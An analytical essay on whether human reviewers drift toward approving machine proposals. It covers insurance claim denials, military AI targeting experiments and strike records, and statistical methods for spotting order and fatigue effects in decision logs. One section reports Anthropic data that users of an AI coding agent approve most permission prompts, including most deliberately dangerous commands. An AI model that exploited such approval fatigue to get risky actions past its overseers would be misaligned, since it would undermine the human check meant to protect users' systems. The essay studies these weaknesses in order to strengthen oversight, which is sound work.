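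Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their main claim for benefits but let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Courthouse News quotes Drozd rejecting Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd was ruling on whether the patients had a case to argue, and did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done.

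In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They say directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under its proposed schedule, the patients' lawyers would ask the court in late October to let them represent everyone affected. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. If the documents include timing records for individual directors, the case could show how long each review took.

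### Permission prompts in coding software

Software developers who use AI coding agents can face a similar stream of requests. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97 percent. Users were much more critical of the plans Claude proposed, rejecting 39 percent.

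Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, testers saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

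This test resembles target review more closely than the parole or screening studies do, because people approved a machine's proposals one after another and nearly all the proposals were presumably safe. The fall from 17 to 5 percent corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 0.75, close to the 0.7 in the newer Israeli parole data.

Anthropic's test is good evidence that people miss dangerous requests but weaker evidence that they get worse over a session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

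It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the fall could reflect a higher criterion, lower sensitivity or both. If sensitivity stayed the same, the criterion rose by about 0.7. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

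### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic suggests that a 97 percent approval rate means many users click by reflex, while acknowledging that most commands are probably safe. But a careful reviewer should approve nearly everything if nearly everything is sound. Let u be the share of nominations that are unsound, and let H and F again be the shares of unsound and sound nominations that the reviewer rejects. The approval rate is

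A = 1 − uH − (1 − u)F

Knowing A alone can't reveal u, H and F. Each of the four invented reviewers below approves 97 percent of 1,000 nominations.

| Reviewer | Unsound nominations | Unsound: rejected | Sound: rejected | Unsound: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful, with a very accurate system | 10 | 9 | 21 | 1 |
| Careless, with a less accurate system | 100 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
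| Rejects 3 percent at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97 |

The rise in Anthropic's figure from 93 to 97 percent is ambiguous for the same reason. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have become better at proposing safe commands. The two figures may also cover different groups of users.

How often reviewers agree with a flag can depend on its source. Facebook removed or restricted content after 19 percent of ordinary users' notices of illegal content, but after 79 percent of those from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have designated for the task. The second figure could be as low as 43 percent, because Meta left out 339 trusted-flagger notices that it could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram, and none of them led to a removal. The gap is probably mainly due to better notices from trusted flaggers, but a gap would also appear if moderators accepted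 their notices without checking.

A high approval rate says more when someone has measured the software's error rate separately. A reviewer can't catch more unsound nominations than the total number rejected, so the share of all nominations that are both unsound and approved is at least

u − (1 − A)

If 10 percent of nominations are unsound and the reviewer approves 97 percent of all nominations, the reviewer approves at least 70 unsound ones in every 1,000 reviewed. The same calculation for Lavender would need an approval rate, which the Israeli military's statements do not give. Another solution is to plant a *seeded case*, a test case with a known right answer, among the real ones. Anthropic's dangerous command was a seeded case that measured H directly.

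Agreement can also be misleading when the machine checks less than the reviewer should. PxDx may rarely make mistakes when comparing two codes, because the task is simple. ProPublica describes a man with bone pain whose vitamin D test Cigna refused to pay for as medically unnecessary. The test found a deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the man had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor ruled that it had been justified. The software could have matched the codes correctly and still produced the wrong result. Similarly, image software may correctly identify a military truck even when the expected harm to civilians would make attacking it unlawful.

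### Where the comparison breaks down

Content moderators and target reviewers both work through many cases in an order they don't control, and some of what they see is distressing. Meta's contracts require the companies that employ its moderators to offer psychological support. But moderators see a different mix of cases, because platforms often let software act alone on clear ones. Social Media Today reports that 94.1 percent of TikTok's 104 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2026 involved no human review. The posts left for moderators are presumably harder, so moderators probably disagree with the software fairly often.

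A targeting reviewer who has to confirm every nomination also gets the obvious ones. That alone would raise the approval rate and give the reviewer more practice at clicking "accept". Moderators may therefore drift less toward agreement than targeting reviewers would.

Mistakes in targeting are more serious, which could have the opposite effect. Facebook can restore a post within the hour and Cigna can pay a claim late, but nobody can undo a strike. Under the rational-inattention model, a reviewer deciding whether someone may be killed should take more care than a doctor signing off a $350 blood test, but a commander who demands a decision every few seconds may remove most of the benefit of that extra care.

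Appeals make errors easier to find in civilian work, though few people appeal. Cigna estimated in a corporate document that 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. PBS News Hour reported that customers of American health insurers appealed about 0.2 percent of more than 49 million denials in 2021. The people a strike kills can't appeal, and an outside investigation may take months or never happen, so a reviewer could make the same mistake many times without hearing about it.

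Military procedures usually involve more people. Cigna replaced a nurse's screening and a doctor's review with a single signature, while the Israeli military describes three human steps before a strike. These steps add little if each person relies on the one before.

Irreversible mistakes are one of the hardest features of target review, and permission prompts carry the same risk because a command can permanently delete a company's data. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, although testers in its experiment approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands. People might be more careful with a system they depend on, but the experiment did not test that.

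## What studies of soldiers and strike records show about target review

Armed forces train soldiers to decide when to kill, so soldiers might check a machine's proposals more carefully than the software testers who approved dangerous commands did. Three experiments with military participants offer some support for this, since participants in all three deferred to the machine less than critics of AI targeting would expect. But the experiments mainly tested how far people trust a single recommendation, so they provide little evidence about how a reviewer treats the two-hundredth nomination of a shift.

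### A replica of a targeting system

The largest of the three is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, worked on it with Michael Gross, a political scientist there, and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech. According to the abstract, which Schneier on Security reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the plan as a survey with simulated scenarios in which participants assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts about a target.

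In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. According to a reader's comment under the Schneier post, this detail consisted of three points of source data, shown in the second experiment. The same reader says that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

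Researchers call this reluctance *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but the experiments compared trust in the machine with trust in people, and a reviewer can trust both too much. Suppose only half of the strikes proposed by each source deserve approval, and participants approve 80 percent of the officers' proposals and 70 percent of the software's. They would be warier of the software but still approve far too many of its nominations.

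The effect of the extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. The abstract describes more thoughtful evaluations, and three pieces of evidence do give a reviewer something to check, but they also make a nomination look better supported, whether or not it is sound. If participants approved more of the software's strikes after seeing the detail, their decisions improved only if they should have approved those additional strikes.

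Another reader of the blog wondered whether the personnel behaved differently because researchers were watching. Many of them had probably heard the accusation that Israeli officers rubber-stamped Lavender's output and knew which answer would look responsible. That could explain some general caution, but it less easily explains why the extra detail removed the gap.

### Cadets and unfamiliar aircraft

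For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten scored ones, with time limits of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they answered, then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

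In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Both figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of those. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent.

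The public also had more reason to take advice from a system that might be more accurate than they were. In the practice rounds they got 52 percent right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 percent. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

The article also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, and concludes that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. That figure looks unreliable. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in roughly 258 of them. The article counts 229 rejections of correct advice, which would mean that cadets rejected it almost nine times in ten. The count probably includes rounds where a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

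Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they were told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference to them. The public did not respond to the information about testing. If reviewers behave like the cadets, what a headquarters tells them about a system's record will affect how readily they defer to it, so an inflated accuracy figure could make them defer too readily.

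Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better performance, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The two groups differed in nationality as well as training, and AI chatbots came into everyday use in the three years between the surveys. The cadets were also volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, who earned a small course bonus for taking part.

The experiment also made independent judgment easier than target review does. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer starts with the machine's label. The advice was also wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A targeting system that is right nine times in ten could therefore produce more deference than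 this experiment did.

Distrusting a machine isn't always the cautious choice. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. In target review, too, a person who overrules the software can approve a strike despite evidence against it in the software's own data.

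### Rifles, cameras and labels

The Australian experiment came closest to actual firing. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. Each officer watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot the person who appeared by moving a crosshair and clicking. They were ordered to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

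In some clips the person aimed a rifle at friendly troops, and in others the person carried only a camera or a phone. Only some clips had boxes and labels like those of image-recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants chose correctly.

If the published model is an ordinary logistic regression, its coefficients imply that in the clearer footage of the first scene, participants were right about 93 percent of the time when the person held a rifle but only 29 percent when the person held a camera, so they would have shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have helped a lot in those clips, but apparently they did not. In the second scene, where a man or woman walked past a friendly soldier, participants were right about 95 percent of the time, so labels could do little to improve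 their accuracy.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trusted what they saw more than the labels. The researchers also told participants beforehand that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The experiment was also small, so even in the model with the most precise estimates, a correct label could have raised or lowered the odds of a right decision by a third or more without the effect reaching statistical significance.

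*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the longer account of the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. The participants could watch a person raise a rifle, but much target review offers no such direct view, as when a reviewer has to decide whether a phone number belongs to a militant. To ignore the machine, that reviewer would have to find other intelligence, which takes time.

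### Ten decisions are not a shift

The West Point cadets made ten scored decisions, and the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. The Australians made 12 decisions and watched about four minutes of video in total. At 80 targets an hour, the rate one American officer estimated for himself, a reviewer would get through 12 targets in nine minutes and a batch of 200 in two and a half hours.

The West Point experiment put people under time pressure, with limits of seven or ten seconds compared with the officer's 45. But neither cadet study compares early decisions with late ones. The harder rounds at West Point always followed the easier ones, so any change in the second half could have come from difficulty rather than position. Neither the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* nor Shereshevsky's account of it mentions a long series, a time limit or any comparison by position.

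These experiments are therefore evidence about reviewers' initial attitudes, and can't settle whether reviewers drift toward approval. A soldier who sees a single machine recommendation, with time to think and heavy civilian harm on the screen, may well be suspicious of it, but may respond differently after reviewing a few hundred ordinary ones.

The two cadet experiments also did not require anyone to watch a screen for hours before deciding, but drone crews and imagery analysts may have to tell friend from enemy at the end of a long night. Military discipline alone would not keep them alert, since Mackworth's observers came from the air force and their attention still faded during a long watch.

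Fatigue of this kind could cause harm even when analysts do not trust the machine too much. An analyst who distrusts the software may still miss a child who crosses the edge of the picture for two seconds, and then approve the nomination based on what looked like an independent check. Experiments that measure only whether people follow advice would not detect this mistake.

### Somalia before and after Maven

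Real strikes involve long operations and real stakes, but the public record omits almost everything needed to study reviewers. The most ambitious attempt to use that record is Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), which The Intercept published in November with Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties. Airwars' own version, Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), relies on Manson's reporting that Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after.

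The first two rows of the table give Airwars' counts, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The third row follows from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |

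Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. The average strike also killed more civilians, but a few strikes with many deaths can raise that average a lot. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five. There were so few strikes in the earlier period that a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

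The rules for strikes also changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who then led American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The designation came nine months before Maven arrived, so the looser rules already applied during part of the "before" period. Officers lower in the chain of command also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

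Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and concedes that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes AI's role almost impossible to establish. He concludes only that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this conclusion, but they don't rule out a benefit that the looser rules concealed.

Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, responded that its technology is critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians. Bot Mutiny notes that the article contains no response from the Pentagon. In an earlier case, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes asking the US military about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any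 part in the targeting. The military later said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that an official had described as AI-assisted.

Even a complete list of AI-assisted strikes would not reveal how reviewers behaved. The number of strikes depends on three things:

strikes = nominations × approval rate × share of approved targets attacked

Strike records don't include rejected targets, so they can't show whether a rise in strikes came from more nominations or from less strict review. Suppose that before Maven, analysts nominated 200 targets, commanders approved 40 percent of them, and aircraft attacked 80 percent of those approved, for a total of 64 strikes. If the software raised nominations to 478 and nothing else changed, there would be 153 strikes. There would also be 153 if nominations stayed at 200 and the approval rate rose to about 96 percent. Reviewers would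 be as strict as before in the first case but would reject almost nothing in the second.

The early software may also have been too inaccurate for reviewers to start approving its detections by habit. Bot Mutiny cites a figure from Manson's book that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 percent. It is unclear whether that applied in Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on footage from there. If most detections were wrong, any habit the reviewers formed would have been to reject them.

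Shabibi also describes a single nomination from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the attack was a grave mistake, but there is no sign that a long batch of nominations contributed to it.

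### Formality or distrust

Many critics expect human approval to become a formality as the number of nominations grows. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an essay from the Canadian research centre CIGI, argues that judgment may become "increasingly procedural" when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The best direct support for this view comes from the officers who described rubber-stamping Lavender's suggestions. Their account concerns real decisions made at operational speed, which no experiment has reproduced, but it is anonymous, and Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within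 seconds were probably wrong.

Shereshevsky replies that legal scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence from the battlefield. He has better data than most of the critics, and the cadet results also suggest that military participants don't simply obey a machine. However, he describes his work as a single study with clear limitations, and his larger worry doesn't depend on bias. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. If software supplies 50 lawful targets a day, there could be far more destruction even if reviewers judge every target correctly.

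Both sides could be right about different points in the same batch. What follows is conjecture. Suppose a reviewer begins by believing that the software is right about 70 percent of the time, and holds that belief about as firmly as if it rested on ten past cases, seven sound and three unsound. Few reviewers learn what became of the targets they approved, so each approval that brings no complaint feels like another success. After n such approvals, the believed odds that a nomination is sound are

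(7 + n) / 3

The image evidence on a doubtful nomination is five times as likely if the nomination is unsound as if it is sound, so the reviewer divides the odds that it is sound by five. In this example, the reviewer wants to be at least 75 percent sure before approving a routine strike and at least 95 percent sure when civilians would probably die.

| Approvals so far without a complaint | Believed share of sound nominations | Chance this one is sound | Routine strike | Strike likely to kill civilians |
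|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 32% | Reject | Reject |
| 50 | 95% | 79% | Approve | Reject |
| 200 | 98.6% | 93% | Approve | Reject |
| 400 | 99.3% | 96% | Approve | Approve |

If the software is actually right 90 percent of the time, this nomination always has a 64 percent chance of being sound, and the reviewer should reject it in every row. At the start, the reviewer is too suspicious of the machine, as the Israeli personnel may have been, and rejects the nomination. After 50 uneventful approvals, the reviewer would approve it as a routine strike but remain strict about civilian harm. An experiment with only a few grave cases would find distrust, while an observer late in a long shift would find almost automatic approval.

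Visible mistakes would slow this down. If the reviewer spotted an error in one of every 20 nominations, their estimate of the share that were sound would settle at about 95 percent and never reach the last two rows. Obvious errors might therefore keep reviewers careful enough to catch subtle ones, and an update that removed only the obvious errors could make them less careful.

The example also assumes that soldiers distrust the machine because they expect it to be wrong. They may instead distrust it because they would have to answer for its mistakes, or because they dislike letting software choose whom to kill. A long run of uneventful approvals would weaken those kinds of distrust much less.

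## How to find order and fatigue effects in decision logs

Strike records leave out the targets that reviewers rejected, and the cadet experiments stopped after about a dozen decisions. A log of every nomination and every answer would fill both gaps. Targeting software presumably keeps much of this information already, since each approval is a click at a known time, but no armed force appears to have published such a log. Anyone analyzing one would need to be careful, because some ordinary features of a log can look like bias in an unbiased reviewer and others can hide real bias.

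### What the log should contain

| Field | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Times when the nomination arrived, the reviewer opened it and the reviewer decided | To separate waiting from looking |
| Position in the batch, and the rule that set the order | To test for drift, and to know whether urgent cases came first |
| Time since the last break and since the start of the shift | To separate the effect of rest from the effect of hours |
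| A code for the reviewer | To compare people with themselves |
| The answer, including referrals and postponements | To see where tired reviewers send hard cases |
| The machine's score and the software version | To notice when an update changes the mix of cases |
| Which images and reports the reviewer opened | To see whether checking gets thinner |
| Later findings about the target | To judge whether the answer was right |

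A log that is complete and in order doesn't need a separate field for the previous decision. But if a nomination disappears from the log when a colleague takes it over, the analyst will pair the next decision with the wrong predecessor. The analyst also has to define what counts as a break. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), a field study of 22 airport baggage screeners, counted two sessions less than two minutes apart as one.

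### A regression for approval

With these fields, one equation can test most of the mechanisms together:

approvalₜ = reviewer + b₁ × position + b₂ × hours on shift + b₃ × approvalₜ₋₁ + b₄ × qualityₜ₋₁ + b₅ × qualityₜ + b₆ × (hours on shift × qualityₜ) + controls + error

Approval is 1 if the reviewer approved the nomination and 0 if not, and t − 1 refers to the previous nomination. The controls include the time of day, the urgency of the case and the software version. Any competent reviewer approves better nominations more often, so b₅ is positive.

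| Coefficient | Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ (position) | Positive | Drift toward approval during a batch |
| b₂ (hours on shift) | Positive or negative | Fatigue that moves the reviewer toward one answer |
| b₃ (previous decision) | Negative | Reversal, as the gambler's fallacy predicts |
| b₃ (previous decision) | Positive | A pull toward repeating the last answer |
| b₄ (previous case's quality) | Negative | Contrast |
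| b₄ (previous case's quality) | Positive | Assimilation to the previous case |
| b₆ (hours × quality) | Negative | Loss of sensitivity, since quality counts for less as the shift goes on |

Narrow bracketing needs one more term, the share of nominations approved so far in the batch.

Quality is the hardest variable to measure. The machine's score is a poor measure because the reviewer can see it, and a reviewer who merely copied it would look highly skilled. A rough measure also makes it harder to separate b₃ from b₄. The last decision reflects details of the previous case that the score leaves out, so a pure contrast effect can show up in b₃ and be mistaken for the gambler's fallacy. Radbruch and Schiprowski dealt with this by using two other evaluators' ratings of every candidate, and a headquarters could do the same by having independent reviewers rate a sample of nominations.

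A negative b₆ can also be misleading. If a reviewer drifts so far that they approve nearly everything, quality will matter less simply because there are few rejections left to explain. A probit model, which works on the same z scale as d′ and c, mostly avoids this.

In the airport study, Buser and colleagues ran such a regression. They modelled each screener's hits using minutes on task, images per minute, the product of the two, the day of the study and the time of day, with terms for each screener and each session. All the measured factors together accounted for 1.8 percent of the variation in hits, while differences between screeners accounted for 9.9 percent. Because hits depended much more on the screener than on time on task, the regression needs a term for the reviewer.

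### Ten nominations and five reviewers

In the invented log below, five reviewers judge the same ten nominations. Each nomination has a true strength from 0 to 10 and deserves approval at 6 or above. The steady reviewer applies that rule. The drifting reviewer lowers the threshold by 0.1 with each case. The reversing reviewer sets it at 6.5 after an approval and 5.5 after a rejection. The contrasting reviewer underrates each case by a fifth of the amount by which the previous case exceeded 6, or overrates it by a fifth of the shortfall. The last reviewer keeps the threshold at 6 but, from the sixth case on, misreads some strengths by up to a point. A means approval and R means rejection.

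| Position | Strength | Steady | Drifting | Reversing | Contrasting | Less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | 6.3 | A | A | R | R | A |
| 3 | 2.0 | R | R | R | R | R |
| 4 | 5.6 | R | R | A | A | R |
| 5 | 6.2 | A | A | R | A | A |
| 6 | 6.1 | A | A | A | A | R |
| 7 | 6.4 | A | A | R | A | A |
| 8 | 5.4 | R | A | R | R | A |
| 9 | 5.3 | R | A | R | R | R |
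| 10 | 8.5 | A | A | A | A | A |

The drifting reviewer approves three of the first five cases and all of the last five. The reversing reviewer never approves two cases in a row, which makes four of the ten decisions wrong. The contrasting reviewer makes mistakes only at positions 2 and 4, just after the extreme cases, and ignores the small differences that follow. The reversing and contrasting reviewers give identical answers for the first four cases, so an analyst could not distinguish them using a log with only very strong and very weak nominations.

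The less sensitive reviewer approves six, three in each half, which is the same total as the steady reviewer. Only the comparison with true strength shows the two errors. In a real log, ten decisions could not establish any of this, because chance variation would obscure every pattern in the table.

### When strong cases come first

Most queues put urgent or high-scoring nominations at the top, so quality changes with position. Suppose 95 percent of the first 50 nominations are sound and 80 percent of the last 50. A reviewer who rejects 80 percent of the unsound nominations and 5 percent of the sound ones throughout the queue will approve 91 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second. The reviewer will seem to be getting stricter even though their error rates have stayed the same.

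The approval rate can also hide real drift in the same queue. It still falls, from 91 to 86 percent, if the reviewer is catching only half of the unsound nominations by the end. Adding the machine's score to the regression helps, but Glöckner points out about the parole data that controlling for a variable may not remove its whole effect if researchers measured it in rough categories or with error.

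The way a batch ends can also bias the results. The parole sessions may have ended before long cases, which were more often favourable, and this would exaggerate any decline in favourable rulings. The airport study probably has the opposite bias. Screeners could continue for up to 60 minutes but could stop earlier if they felt tired, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes. Screeners still working after 55 minutes had presumably felt alert enough to go on, so the last part of the record may understate fatigue. Fixing the length of each batch before it begins avoids both problems, provided that reviewers who stop early stay in the analysis.

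### How a regression can invent reversals

A regression of each decision on the previous one has to allow for some reviewers being stricter than others. Suppose half the reviewers approve 85 percent of nominations, half approve 95 percent, and none of them has an order effect. An approval makes it more likely that the reviewer is a lenient one, so the next nomination is 2.8 percentage points more likely to be approved than after a rejection. This difference could hide an order effect as large as the asylum judges'.

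The usual way to account for differences in approval rates is a *fixed effect*, a separate baseline for each reviewer, or for each reviewer on each day. But this creates a false negative correlation between successive decisions. For example, if a reviewer approves 10 of 20 nominations on Tuesday, in random order, the other 19 decisions include 9 approvals (47.4 percent) when the current decision is an approval, and 10 (52.6 percent) when it is a rejection. A regression that measures decisions against Tuesday's average will therefore make an approval seem to lower the chance that the next nomination is approved by 5.3 points, even though the earlier decision had no effect on the later one.

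Economists call this the *Nickell bias*, after Stephen Nickell, who, as *Back to Feedback* (2025) recounts, worked out its size in 1981. *Real-time Monitoring of Economic Shocks using Company Websites* (2025) gives the usual approximation:

bias ≈ −(1 + ρ) / (T − 1)

Here ρ is the true effect of the previous decision and T is the number of decisions behind each baseline. With 20 independent decisions, the bias is about −0.05. At 5 percentage points, it is larger than the asylum judges' effect of 3.3 points and more than three times the umpires' 1.5. If a reviewer had the same effect as the judges, the regression estimate would be about 8 points instead of 3.3.

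The bias shrinks as T grows, to −0.02 with 50 decisions and −0.005 with 200. Chen and colleagues had about 420 decisions per judge, so using one baseline for each judge's whole career would have added only about −0.002. Consistent with this, they found that fixed effects made their estimates only slightly more negative. The bias is a greater risk with daily baselines, which an analyst of targeting might well want because moods, missions and software change from day to day.

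For their main results, Chen and colleagues replaced the baselines with the average of the judge's recent decisions and the average of the judge's other decisions in similar cases. Both averages leave out the current decision, because including it would bring back the false reversal. They also left it out when deciding which judges counted as moderate. But an average of only a few decisions is a noisy measure of a judge's leniency, so some of the upward bias may remain.

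Another check is to shuffle the recorded answers within each reviewer's day a thousand times and run the regression on each shuffle. The average result shows how much reversal the method finds even when earlier answers have no effect on later ones. The test is fair only if the cases came in random order.

A related error can occur without a regression. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that in a finite sequence of coin flips, the share of heads among flips that follow heads is on average below one half. Three flips have eight possible sequences, six of which contain at least one flip that follows a head. The shares of heads on those flips are 0, 0, 1, 0, ½ and 1, which average 5/12. The average is below one half because each sequence gets the same weight, regardless of how many flips follow heads. HHH has two such flips, both heads, but counts no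 more than HTT, which has one.

The error grows with the length of the streak. In a series of 100 coin flips, the expected share of heads among flips that follow five heads in a row is 0.35. The best-known example of the error is in a 1985 study of basketball, which concluded that players who had just hit several shots were no more likely to hit the next. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the calculation, they found clear evidence of hot streaks in the same data.

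A targeting analyst could make this mistake by calculating the rejection rate just after a rejection in each batch, then averaging those rates. If a reviewer rejects one nomination in ten at random, in batches of 20, the formula for streaks of one gives an average of 6.8 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent. An effect like the asylum judges' would produce almost the same fall, from 10 to 7 percent. Pooling the decisions from many batches before calculating the rate removes most of the error, but only for one reviewer at a time, because pooling different reviewers mixes strict and lenient people again.

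### Shuffled queues and repeat reviews

Statistical corrections matter less if the software randomizes the order of nominations. A launcher about to fire has to be reviewed before a parked truck, but two parked trucks can be reviewed in either order with little harm. Shuffling nominations within each urgency class would break the link between position and quality, and comparing early and late approval rates would then test for drift.

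The English mammogram trial shows that a live service can randomize the order of review. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had the screening service's own software randomly choose the reading order just before a reader opened each batch, so nobody could arrange cases around it. The software also stored both readers' decisions, the times and the results of later tests, including biopsies. In targeting, unlike in the trial, shuffling would remove useful context, because vehicles in one column are easier to interpret together than an hour apart. The software should probably shuffle groups of related nominations and keep each group together.

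Overlapping shifts can help when shuffling is impossible, because fresh and tired staff draw from the same queue at the same hour. They helped in the case of the Swedish nurses.

Repeat reviews can detect smaller effects with the same number of nominations. The software gives each nomination to two reviewers, early in one person's batch and late in the other's, and hides the first answer from the second reviewer. Differences in quality between nominations then cancel out. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 nominations this way and approve 890 in both positions, 30 only in the late position and 10 only in the early one. The approval rate is 90 percent early and 92 percent late. Because the same nominations appear in both positions, the 30-to-10 split is strong evidence of drift (p is about 0.002), whereas the same two-point gap between two separate sets of 1,000 could easily be chance (p is about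 0.12). The software has to choose at random which reviewer gets the late copy, or a difference between two people will look like an effect of position.

If headquarters also wants to test a new screen, such as one that hides the machine's score, switching it on for whole shifts is safer than switching it on for randomly chosen nominations. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) warns that randomizing by nomination assumes people decide each case independently. A reviewer who has just worked without a score may also look harder at the next nomination, even if its score is shown, and the comparison would then understate the new screen's effect.

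### False bombs in real luggage

Unlike these methods, seeded cases can show whether the early or the late answer was right, because the person who planted them knows the correct answer. The idea is older than airport security. According to Schwaninger and Wales in *One year later*, Broadbent wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested it for radar operators and factory inspectors.

Airports now do it on a large scale with *threat image projection*. Software adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the object was a test. If it was, the screener must check the bag again without the false image, in case it also holds a real threat. European rules require extra training for anyone whose score falls below a set level, and some airports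 attach rewards or penalties to the scores.

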